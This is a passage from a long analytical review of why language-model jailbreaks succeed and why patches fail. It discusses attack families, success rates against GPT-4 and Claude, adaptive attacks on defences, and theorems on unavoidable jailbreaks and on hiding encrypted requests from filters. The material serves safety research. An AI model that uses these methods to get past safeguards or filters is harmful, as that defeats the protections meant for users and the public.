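The original comparison had another flaw, because the roleplay prompts for Llama and the Qwen models also lacked the usual system message. However, Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same loss of signal, and the experiment that added and removed components kept the system message constant. The harmless counterparts were not independently validated. The study covers only English requests and, in its main tests, models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the particular heads may not matter in other models.

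### Cases the two categories do not sort

Low-resource languages are a standard example of mismatched generalization, so the test predicts that the harm signal should be missing. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that the signal was still present, even though refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9 percent in high-resource languages to 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. When requests were scored along a harm direction learned from high-resource languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time in most languages.

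Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, which made them less likely to reach the level associated with refusal. Adding the harm direction often restored refusal, but it had to be added more strongly than in high-resource languages. After the researchers applied their correction, two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the model answered even though the classifier had labelled them harmful and the direction had been added. In Gemma, 94 percent of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

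The second half of the proposed test is therefore too strict. Either the recognition of harm or the habit of refusing can fail to carry over to a new kind of input. A missing harm signal is evidence for mismatched generalization, but a strong one does not rule it out. To identify the cause, a researcher also has to check whether the prompt adds pressure against refusing. A roleplay adds several conflicting instructions, while a translated request adds none.

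Even with this addition, many jailbreaks will not have a single clear cause. In the log-odds formula for refusing, conflicting instructions and unfamiliar input can both shrink the reward gap, and one prompt can contain both. For instance, the jailbreak that Anthropic traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a disguised request with the pressure to finish a sentence. It makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed than which one was responsible.

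Published classifications reflect this difficulty. Wei and colleagues put a demand for short words under competing objectives but a demand for an unusual output format under mismatched generalization, although either demand could make the model's usual refusals unlikely. They put attacks that request a compliant opening under competing objectives, while *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* puts the closely related practice of writing the opening for the model under mismatched generalization. The taxonomy has separate categories for mixed attacks and for automatically generated strings, whose success it attributes to a lack of robustness. It also places persuasion under competing objectives, although measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that persuasion often changes how the model represents the request.

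### Other explanations

Some researchers think of a pretrained model as a mixture of characters, because it has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. On this view, safety training makes one polite and cautious character much more likely to answer, but a prompt can make another one more likely. This explains why a fictional setting can change many aspects of an answer at once, including its tone and whether it helps with a crime. The view is also compatible with the model still having an internal signal that the request is harmful, since a villain in a story may know that a plan is harmful.

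The roleplay study gives this explanation only limited support. Describing a persona added just 12 points once the scenario and instructions were in place, a smaller effect than we would expect if the choice of character were decisive. This may understate the persona's effect, because the other components had already produced many harmful answers and left less room for an increase. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the influential heads in Llama distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. When they transferred head outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out an activity into prompts that asked it to analyse one, harmful answers fell by 44 to 59 points. But transfers between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed the results, so the heads may have been responding to the wording.

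Attacks that fill a prompt with examples of compliance exploit a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* places these attacks under competing objectives and cites evidence that they can work even when the examples and the final request are about different subjects. In the log-odds formula, the examples make refusal less likely, so the attack is consistent with competing objectives. But learning from examples is a more specific explanation. It suggests that adding examples should strengthen the attack and that models better at learning from their prompts should be more vulnerable, while a conflict between objectives does not by itself imply either.

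Both explanations describe ways a prompt can put pressure on a model, so they mostly add detail to the 2023 account. Missing information is a more serious rival explanation, because a model that lacks information can give harmful help without making a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same question about the dangers of a common medicine, and one of them intends to hurt someone. Answering helps that person, but refusing fails the other 999. Better training could help the model choose the better policy, but no amount of training on the text could teach it to tell these people apart, because their messages are identical.

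A person can also divide a harmful task into harmless questions and ask them in separate conversations. Each question may deserve an answer, since the harm arises only when someone combines the results, and no single prompt contains the evidence that would justify a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested a different attack, which broke up sensitive phrases within a single prompt and succeeded on 34 percent of requests for GPT-4 and 59 percent for Claude v1.3. In that attack, the prompt contained the whole request, so the model could have refused.

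In such cases the harm signal should be low because the text is harmless on its own, so a low signal doesn't prove that safety training failed to generalize. The past-tense questions are a partial example, and so is persuasion if the rewording supplies a believable innocent purpose. A developer would need information from outside the prompt, such as who is asking or what else they have asked.

Whether these cases count as jailbreaks depends partly on the definition. Answering one harmless part of a task does not meet Wei and colleagues' standard for a successful attack, even if the person eventually gets what they wanted.

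### Whether the account makes predictions

An explanation that could fit any result would be of little use, but Wei and colleagues did make some predictions. They listed translation as one disguise that safety training might not cover, and in October 2023 *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that GPT-4 often gave coherent and harmful answers to translated requests. Tests by Zhu and colleagues also support the expectation that later models would read more ciphers, but they do not show that those models became easier to attack.

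Wei and colleagues also asked each model to obscure a request in a way it could still understand. Claude came up with Base64 on its own, and GPT-4 used altered spelling in Spanish. Researchers can thus use the account to search for forms that a model understands but its safety training probably omits.

Mismatched generalization is much less useful for predicting which of those forms will work. Few people in 2023 would have picked out the past tense as a weakness, since it is common and easy to read. Once the attack had succeeded, it was easy to conclude that the safety data must have lacked such questions, but if it had failed, it would have been just as easy to conclude that the data must have covered them. Mismatched generalization can therefore explain any result but can't predict one, unless there is evidence about coverage other than whether the model refuses.

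*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested several models on translated harmful requests and found that simple translation now seldom works as a jailbreak. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, at 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Kiswahili. Every model still did best in English, although the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

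If developers added safety examples in these languages, the improvement fits the 2023 account. If they did not, refusal has generalized to new languages without such examples, which would count against the claim that larger models and more data cannot solve the problem by themselves. The study attributes the improvement to recent changes in the models' guardrails, which favours the first interpretation, but outsiders cannot check what the developers changed.

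Mismatched generalization can be tested as an explanation when the safety training data is known. It would count against the explanation if models reliably refused harmful requests in many forms that they could read but had not seen in safety training, especially if they became more reliable as their abilities grew. It would also count against it if attacks worked as often on kinds of input that safety training covered well as on kinds it left out. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that models do not group attacks as people do, so to make a useful prediction, researchers would also need to set a measure of similarity before they attack the model.

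If a jailbreak works because of competing objectives, it should become less effective when researchers weaken the pull of pretraining and instruction following but keep the same safety examples. If it worked just as well, the conflict would not be the cause. Internal measurements could also count against this explanation. Suppose that in most roleplay and compliant-opening attacks the harm signal disappeared by the time the model began to answer, and that restoring this signal alone brought back refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Because the conflicting instructions would still be there, the failure would have come from how the model represented the request. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by editing activations, but some of their edits also caused many refusals of harmless requests, so their results do not settle this question.

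## Why patching one exploit leaves others open

If jailbreaks come from the way developers train models, fixing the known ones should not stop new ones from appearing. This is the most practical claim Wei and colleagues make, because developers often patch a jailbreak by training or filtering against one known exploit or family of exploits. How much the claim matters depends on how well a patch works against exploits other than the ones that prompted it.

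### The argument

The reasoning has three premises:

1. Many different inputs can get a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request, because they set its other objectives against refusal or because its safety training does not cover them.
2. A patch adds examples or a filter for one pattern, so it changes the response to that pattern and to whatever the model or filter treats as similar.
3. A patch leaves the rest of the training objective in place and does not extend safety training to the other forms of text that the model can read.

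The conclusion is that inputs outside the patched pattern continue to work.

In the invented log-odds example, a context that made refusal an unlikely continuation lowered the chance of refusing from 99.3 to 12 percent. A developer could train the model on that context until it reliably refused again. But the chance would still be 12 percent in a different context that made refusal equally unlikely, unless the training also generalized to it.

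Most of the disagreement is about how often a patch generalizes to other exploits. If patches generalize widely, a few of them could cover nearly everything an attacker might try, and the conclusion that patching one exploit leaves others open would be true but unimportant. The argument doesn't establish how many exploits remain after a patch or how hard they are to find. It also doesn't establish that some exploit must always remain, which would take a mathematical proof.

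### How software patches differ

If a website lets customers read each other's invoices because its code doesn't check who owns them, a developer can add the check and confirm that the fault is gone. A language model's refusals depend on billions of weights rather than on one check in the code, and a training patch adjusts those weights until the model responds better to the new examples. The developer can test whether the old attack still works, but cannot read the weights to find out which other attacks work.

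Software also has classes of error that keep coming back. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for a piece of data, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Programmers patched these errors one at a time for decades and kept finding more. Design changes were far more effective, particularly programming languages that check each memory access or reject code that could make the mistake. Programs in older languages still have the problem. Patching therefore works well on an isolated mistake, but mistakes that share a cause call for a change to that cause.

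Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to flaws in the training methods themselves. They write that current methods often fail to be "safe by design", meaning that they would leave weaknesses to exploit even if carried out perfectly.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that the difficulties of securing machine learning are in many ways not unique to it. Although models are hard to interpret and a defender cannot always tell an attack from an unfamiliar but genuine input, security researchers already work with unpredictable bugs and very large bodies of code. One fundamental difference seems to be that the designer of a programming language can define a memory error exactly and write a rule that excludes it, whereas "harmful" content has no formal definition. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without one, nobody can yet write the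 equivalent rule for a language model.

### Claude v1.3 and roleplay

Claude v1.3, one of the models in the 2023 experiment, had probably received a patch of this kind. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful roleplay. Two popular roleplay prompts worked on GPT-4 for more than half of the curated requests but never worked on Claude. Claude refused even when the researchers put a harmless question about a mythical creature inside these prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse the form of the prompt regardless of its content.

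Claude's protection against roleplay attacks did not extend much to other methods. Of the 29 methods that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude, including controls, 16 produced at least one harmful answer. The best method succeeded on 27 of the 32 requests, and others succeeded on the remaining five. The researchers concluded that targeted training is insufficient.

They also state that every roleplay attack failed against Claude, but their results show that one prompt combining roleplay with another technique succeeded 9 percent of the time. That is only three harmful answers, so it may not mean much, but it suggests that Claude's protection against plain roleplay did not fully carry over to the combined version.

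GPT-4 had a similar gap. The hostile system prompt worked on about half of the requests, but the same text never worked when a user sent it as an ordinary message. A model that refuses a text in one position can evidently still comply with it in another.

The most successful attacks in the experiment combined several simple ones.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
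| Rules against refusal language | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |
| All three, with restrictions on style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with further demands on content and format | 94% | 81% |

On the larger set of 317 requests, the combination in the last row succeeded 93 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 87 percent on Claude.

An attacker could also try the three simple attacks one after another. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on 61 percent of requests for GPT-4 and 48 percent for Claude. Combining them in one prompt did about as well on GPT-4 and better on Claude, although the difference on Claude is only about six of the 32 requests. The compliant opening never worked alone on Claude, so a developer who tested each technique separately would have found nothing to fix in it. The figures do not show whether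 it contributed to the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also found in 2026 that combining techniques raised the success rate, but it tested only one 20-billion-parameter model on 70 prompts.

### Counting combinations and attempts

Wei and colleagues suggest that combined attacks may be the hardest to defend against because there can be so many of them. Suppose an attacker knows twelve ways to disguise a request and can use any combination of one or more. That gives 2¹² − 1, or 4,095, combinations. A thirteenth disguise raises the total to 8,191. If a developer had to patch every combination separately, each new model ability that attackers could use as a disguise would roughly double the work.

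A patch that made the model refuse every harmful request using a particular disguise, alone or with others, would remove 2,048 of the 4,095 combinations at once, and twelve such patches would remove them all. The number of combinations therefore matters only to the extent that safety fails to transfer from single disguises to combinations. The 4,095 also include combinations that the model could not read or that would spoil its answer.

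Repeated attempts pose a different problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 28 attempts, the number of methods that Wei and colleagues pooled, has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A patch that halved the success rate to 2.5 percent would lower that chance to 51 percent, but the attacker could raise it back to 76 percent by roughly doubling the number of attempts to 57. To hold the chance of any success in 28 attempts to 5 percent, the developer would have to reduce the success rate for each attempt to about 0.18 percent.

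Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get answered than others. In the extreme case, every method would work on the same 5 percent of requests and none would work on the rest. Trying all 28 methods would then succeed on 5 percent of requests, the same as trying one.

The results on the larger set allow a rough check of whether attacks succeed independently. Wei and colleagues ran three attacks there, which succeeded on 93, 86 and 86 percent of requests for GPT-4. If the attacks were independent, less than one request would have survived all three, but about 13 did. GPT-4 evidently resisted some requests well enough to withstand every attack. On Claude, one attack never worked and the others succeeded on 87 and 89 percent. If those two were independent, 98.6 percent of requests would fall to at least one of them, and the observed figure was 99 percent. Trying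 several different attacks can therefore help an attacker about as much as independence implies, or considerably less.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had seen defences for image classifiers fail one after another before they began working on jailbreaks. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximizes the classifier's error while altering no pixel by more than a limit ε, often 0.031 of the full brightness range, or 8 steps out of 256. The usual method follows the gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a slight change in each pixel.

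*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless. The classifier still made the same kinds of mistake, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. They also pointed out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

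The other two defences trained the classifier on attacked images. The more successful one chose the weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of error(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)]

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and every pixel of δ stays within ε. The inner maximum means that training searches for a new attack on the current classifier at every step. Under attack, this classifier still labelled 47 percent of images correctly. An ordinary classifier on the same kind of image reached 95 percent when nobody was attacking it.

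The less successful version generated its strongest training attacks in advance, against an earlier model. It labelled only 15 percent of images correctly, even though the attacker could change each pixel only about half as much. The two methods also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that training on a fixed set of known attacks protects less well than continually searching for new ones. Even the better method gave only limited protection against other kinds of changes to the image.

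Defenders then began testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Almost no published defences included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. A common mistake among defenders was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, so withstanding one strong attack is little evidence that a defence will withstand the next.

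Image classifiers are only a partial guide to jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues argue that language models are harder to defend because an attacker can submit any text, with no equivalent of the limit ε on changes to an image. They also consider the argument that language models could be easier to defend, because a model could refuse to give bomb instructions in any context, whereas an image classifier must stop labelling cats as guacamole but still recognize guacamole. They reply that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions.

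### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated this kind of test on twelve defences for language models, including protective text added to the prompt, further training on known attacks and separate filters. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested the defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power.

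Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences. Their automated methods proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences by hand. The attack success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the twelve. The researchers checked the attacks manually to make sure the scoring system hadn't counted failures as successes.

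In the main results, the evidence on jailbreaks covers only two of the twelve defences, because the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection. One of the two, RPO, adds text that its designers optimized to prevent harmful answers. One automated attack method succeeded against it 98 percent of the time, and another succeeded 96 percent of the time. The other defence, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful output, and attacks on it succeeded every time.

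The types of attack that worked did not differ measurably between models with the added protective text and the same models without it. This is close to what the patching argument predicts. The text blocked a fixed set of prompts but left the models open to the same techniques in other wording.

Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested against prompt injection let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. Many of the successful prompts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many innocent ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

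These results show that a determined attacker can defeat the defences, but not how difficult it is. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and deliberately did not study the resources an attack requires, which matter a great deal for judging how well models are protected in 2026. People were also better than automated search at finding attacks. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, so a defence that survives an automated test may still fail against a resourceful person.

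### Patches that cover a family of attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that patches can generalize. It assumes that new jailbreaks will keep appearing and examines how quickly a developer can block each one. The experiment used six attack strategies, including encoded requests, long prompts full of examples of compliance, and conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. The developer saw as few as one successful example of each.

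A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, covering other harmful subjects. The researchers used these attacks, together with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that checked each request before it reached the main model. Averaged over three main models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new requests that used the same strategies. It fell more than 15-fold on variants the filter had not seen, such as requests in Morse code after training on other encodings.

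The imitation attacks were responsible for much of the improvement. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded an average of 12 percent of the time when the filter learned only from the observed examples, and about 1.3 percent when it learned from the full set of imitations. Rules that matched patterns of characters worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did. The filter caused very few extra refusals of harmless requests, although this may be partly because the harmless prompts used to train and test it came from the same collection.

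In the illustration with 28 independent attempts, a 15-fold reduction would lower the chance of at least one success from 76 to 9 percent. That is a large practical gain, and it weakens any argument that assumes each patch stops only one prompt. The gain depends on all 28 attempts coming from attack families that the filter has learned to recognize. Peng and colleagues tested only variants of the same six strategies. They prepared the variants to simulate attackers who adapt, which is an easier test than letting someone search for a way past the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it.

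Rapid response also requires the developer to notice a jailbreak before it does serious harm. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can identify harmful answers even if the system cannot stop them as they are written. Relying on later review may be acceptable if misuse requires many exchanges over a long period, but it offers little protection if a single answer can cause a catastrophe.

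### What ordinary users attempt

A developer's patches may also do better in practice than in adversarial tests, because most users are less inventive than researchers. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected over 2 million real conversations with chatbots, some from communities interested in breaking chatbots. They analysed a sample of about 104,000, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Only three of 36 comparisons between types of conversation showed even a small difference.

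Creo and colleagues also tracked one collection of conversations, WildChat, over time. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages changed little, but the chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute this change to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and dispute the idea of an endless arms race in which attacks become ever more sophisticated.

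The study's definition of a jailbreak limits what its results can establish. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if automatic scores rated both the user and the chatbot as toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition could include an exchange of insults and might miss a polite, accurate explanation of how to make a poison. A tool that looks for toxic language might also miss an encoded request. The improvement over time was a single step in one collection, so it doesn't establish a steady trend.

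Simple jailbreaks are also poor evidence that attackers are running out of options. The past-tense questions that jailbroke GPT-4o were short and simple. Users may have had no reason to develop anything more elaborate while simple methods still worked, and there may be many such methods.

Rando and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which depends on how often typical attempts succeed, from worst-case safety, which depends on whether any attack succeeds. This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Patches can greatly improve average-case safety by blocking the methods that most people use. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they argue that worst-case safety has barely improved. Developers' frequent, unannounced updates make it hard for outsiders to measure either kind of progress.

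The two kinds of safety are connected because many people can use an attack that one person discovers. Creo and colleagues call the balance they observed fragile for this reason. A researcher might publish an attack more sophisticated than anything ordinary users would devise, and those users could copy it before developers had time to respond.

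## What the impossibility proofs establish

The failure of past patches does not prove that every future patch will fail, so several groups have tried to prove mathematically that some jailbreak always remains. Each proof applies only to models or filters that meet certain conditions, and its practical importance depends on whether real systems meet them.

### The mixture theorem

A language model learns from many sources of text, and some of them show behaviour that its developer doesn't want. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent this by writing the probability that the model gives to any passage as a weighted sum:

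P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt, and safety training makes this share small. The equation is one way to formalize the idea that a model is a mixture of characters.

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They require the average score of P₋ to be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. They also require P₋ to stay distinguishable from P₊: when P₋ writes a passage, the log-probability of each new sentence must be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average. (These uses of β and γ have nothing to do with the weights in the training objective.)

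Their Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The margin ε can be as small as one likes, and the logarithms are natural.

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the text comes from the ill-behaved component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)]

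The first factor is the odds before the prompt, and the second measures how much more likely the prompt is under the ill-behaved component, P₋, than under P₊. Suppose the prompt is sampled from P₋. Each sentence then adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the second factor, so *n* sentences add more than *n*β on average. At least one prompt must do as well as the average. If that prompt is long enough, the odds favor P₋ so heavily that the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's average score then differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(*s*)/P₋(*s*)]. Making P₊(*s*)/P₋(*s*) smaller than αε/4 keeps the difference below ε, and taking logarithms gives the prompt length in the theorem.

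For example, suppose log(1/α) is 20, which makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, about 1 in 485 million. With β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the guaranteed prompt is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4, sentences long. If better safety training squares α, log(1/α) becomes 40 and α falls to about 1 in 235 quadrillion, but the guaranteed prompt grows to only about 4.4 sentences.

Making a behaviour rarer gives little protection because each sentence of the prompt multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a developer makes the behaviour 22,000 times rarer, the attacker needs only one more sentence. As long as α is above zero and the other conditions hold, some finite prompt is long enough to elicit the behaviour.

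Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common protections. If the developer places a protective text before the user's prompt, the guaranteed attack gets longer in proportion to that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text in total. Generating *n* answers and showing only the best one adds just log(*n*)/β sentences to the attack. Choosing from 1,000 answers would lengthen the prompt in the example from 2.4 to 3.1 sentences.

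### Measurements on Llama 2

Researchers have no way to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements that showed the bad side of "agreeableness", then treated this copy as P₋ and the unmodified chat model as P₊. The divergence between them suggested a β of about 20.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chat model increasingly long passages written by an ill-behaved copy of itself. The chat model's predictions moved toward those of the copy, and fitting a line to the first three sentences gave a value of about 3 for log(1/α)/β. Its own answers turned bad at roughly that length. A protective text at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

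The result depended on formatting. The chat model resisted the bad statements when plain line breaks separated them, which is why it could serve as P₊ in the first experiment. It stopped resisting in the second, where chat turn markers separated the statements. If the ill-behaved copy were a true component of the chat model, enough of its text should have shifted the model in either format. So either the passages with line breaks were too short or the copy was not a component. The experiments show that a model can shift in the way the theorem describes, but they don't establish that it is a mixture of the required kind. They also measured attitudes (the other trait was opposition to immigration) rather than refusals of harmful requests.

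Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained model and found a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which lowers α and raises β. If training squared α in the example and doubled β, the guaranteed prompt length would fall from 2.4 to 2.2 sentences, and the safer model would be slightly easier to prompt into bad behaviour. They leave the conjecture open, and the evidence for it is weak. The pretrained model received line breaks and the chat model received turn markers, so some of the difference in β may come from the format.

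### What the theorem needs from a model

A model's distribution can always be written as a sum of two parts. The demanding condition is that the ill-behaved part must stay bad and distinguishable from the other part however long the text becomes.

A jar holds 500 million coins, one of which has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly. After 29 heads in a row, the coin is more likely to be the two-headed one than an ordinary one. But if the person draws a new coin from the jar before every toss, a run of heads doesn't change the odds for the next toss.

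The theorem assumes a model like the first case, in which the prompt gradually reveals which coin is being used. A model like the second would have the same tiny chance of writing a bad sentence at every point, and no prompt could increase it. A behaviour can therefore be possible without having the persistent component that the theorem requires.

Chat models clearly respond to context, and prompts full of compliant examples work as jailbreaks, so the first case is often the better description. Recovery training moves a model only part of the way toward the second. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result holds even if the difference between the components shrinks with length, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that the total keeps growing. If the total levels off, an attacker cannot overcome a small enough α.

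A limit on prompt length could also block the guaranteed attack, and Wolf and colleagues mention this as a safeguard "in theory", but it would rarely help in practice. With β at 10, the guaranteed prompt would exceed a limit of 1,000 sentences only if α had more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the length needed, so a shorter prompt may work even when the guaranteed one is too long.

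### A statistical bound

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove their result without assuming a persistent component. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the request is about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Their main assumption about the model is that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. This is plausible because a language model normally gives every token some probability. They also cite experiments in which researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing the method of selecting tokens.

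The model's probabilities for all possible answers to a request can be treated as a point in space. Su and colleagues call the point harmful if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least *p*, because an attacker who asks 1/*p* times can then expect to receive one. They assume that the attacker can move the point by up to a fixed distance by rewording the query. For a given harmful concept, the probability that training has produced a model the attacker can jailbreak is then at least

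1 − *g*(1 − Φ)

Φ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the attacker's reach and the share of possible answers that are harmful. Su and colleagues argue that this share is large, because a training corpus contains many ways to phrase a harmful answer and developers can write comparatively few safe ones. The factor *g* measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach, compared with an even spread over all possible points.

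If Φ is 0.98 and *g* is 1, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 98 percent. With the same Φ, the bound falls to 80 percent when *g* is 10 and guarantees nothing when *g* is 50 or more. Safety training is meant to make *g* large, so the bound is weakest for the models on which that training has worked best. Su and colleagues titled the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but they state that it holds only if training has not concentrated models in an extremely safe area. They also assume, rather than prove, that the attacker can find the rewording.

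Su and colleagues trace the harmful answers that survive training to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In the exact solution of the training objective, no finite reward can reduce an answer's probability to zero if the reference model gives that answer a positive probability. They therefore changed the reference for harmful prompts by giving the reference model a preface that asked for a safe and ethical response. Average attack success fell from 42 to 37 percent on one benchmark and from 28 to 21 percent on another, with a small loss of helpfulness. Adding the preface to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe. The experiment supports the view that the reference model contributes to jailbreaks, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

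### Detectors and filters

A developer might accept that a model will sometimes fail and rely on a separate program to catch the failures. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), marked as work in progress, argues that for some models no perfect jailbreak detector can exist. Its proof considers the most powerful model that attackers can jailbreak. If a perfect detector existed for that model, a developer could use it to replace every jailbroken answer with a refusal. Because the paper counts alignment as part of a model's power, the model with the detector would be more powerful than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful.

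The argument does not work as written. Attackers could not jailbreak a model with a perfect detector attached, so the combination would not be a more powerful jailbreakable model. If the detector is only very good, the contradiction still requires a most powerful model to exist. Rao and colleagues assume that one does, but there might instead be an endless series of increasingly powerful models.

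They also claim that a weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger one, where "stronger" means at least as good at everything and better at something. This holds in extreme cases, since a model that has never seen Tamil cannot recognize a harmful request in Tamil. But a model can be worse at Tamil and still understand it well enough to notice harm, and the proof assumes without justification that the worse model cannot.

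Rao and colleagues illustrate the claim with three jailbreaks translated into Tamil. They had GPT-4o, a Tamil version of Llama and the original Llama-2 respond to each jailbreak, then asked each model to judge all nine responses. GPT-4o judged seven correctly, the Tamil Llama judged two correctly, and Llama-2 judged none correctly. The researchers predicted this order, but nine responses is a very small sample. Although GPT-4o was the strongest model, it did not judge its own responses reliably. It was right about only one of those three, compared with all six from the weaker models.

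*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more rigorous argument about filters that run faster than the model they protect. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when *r* to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square *t* times in sequence, and that extra computers don't help.

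The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the factors of *n*. If *r* is 2, *t* is 10 and *n* is 77, the slow method takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ to get the answer, 16.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like a string of random numbers. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely words, so the attacker can substitute the encrypted request for those numbers and generate a prompt that reads like ordinary text. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it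 cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a model built to do this is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, goes further than the theorem does.

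Ball and colleagues prove that filters that rewrite prompts to destroy the hidden message also fail, if text can carry a statistical watermark that survives the same kinds of edits. Their result for filters that read the model's answers holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. It requires the harm to be hidden in the answer, because a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. The result is therefore more relevant to a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients than to plain instructions for a weapon.

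### The argument from Gödel

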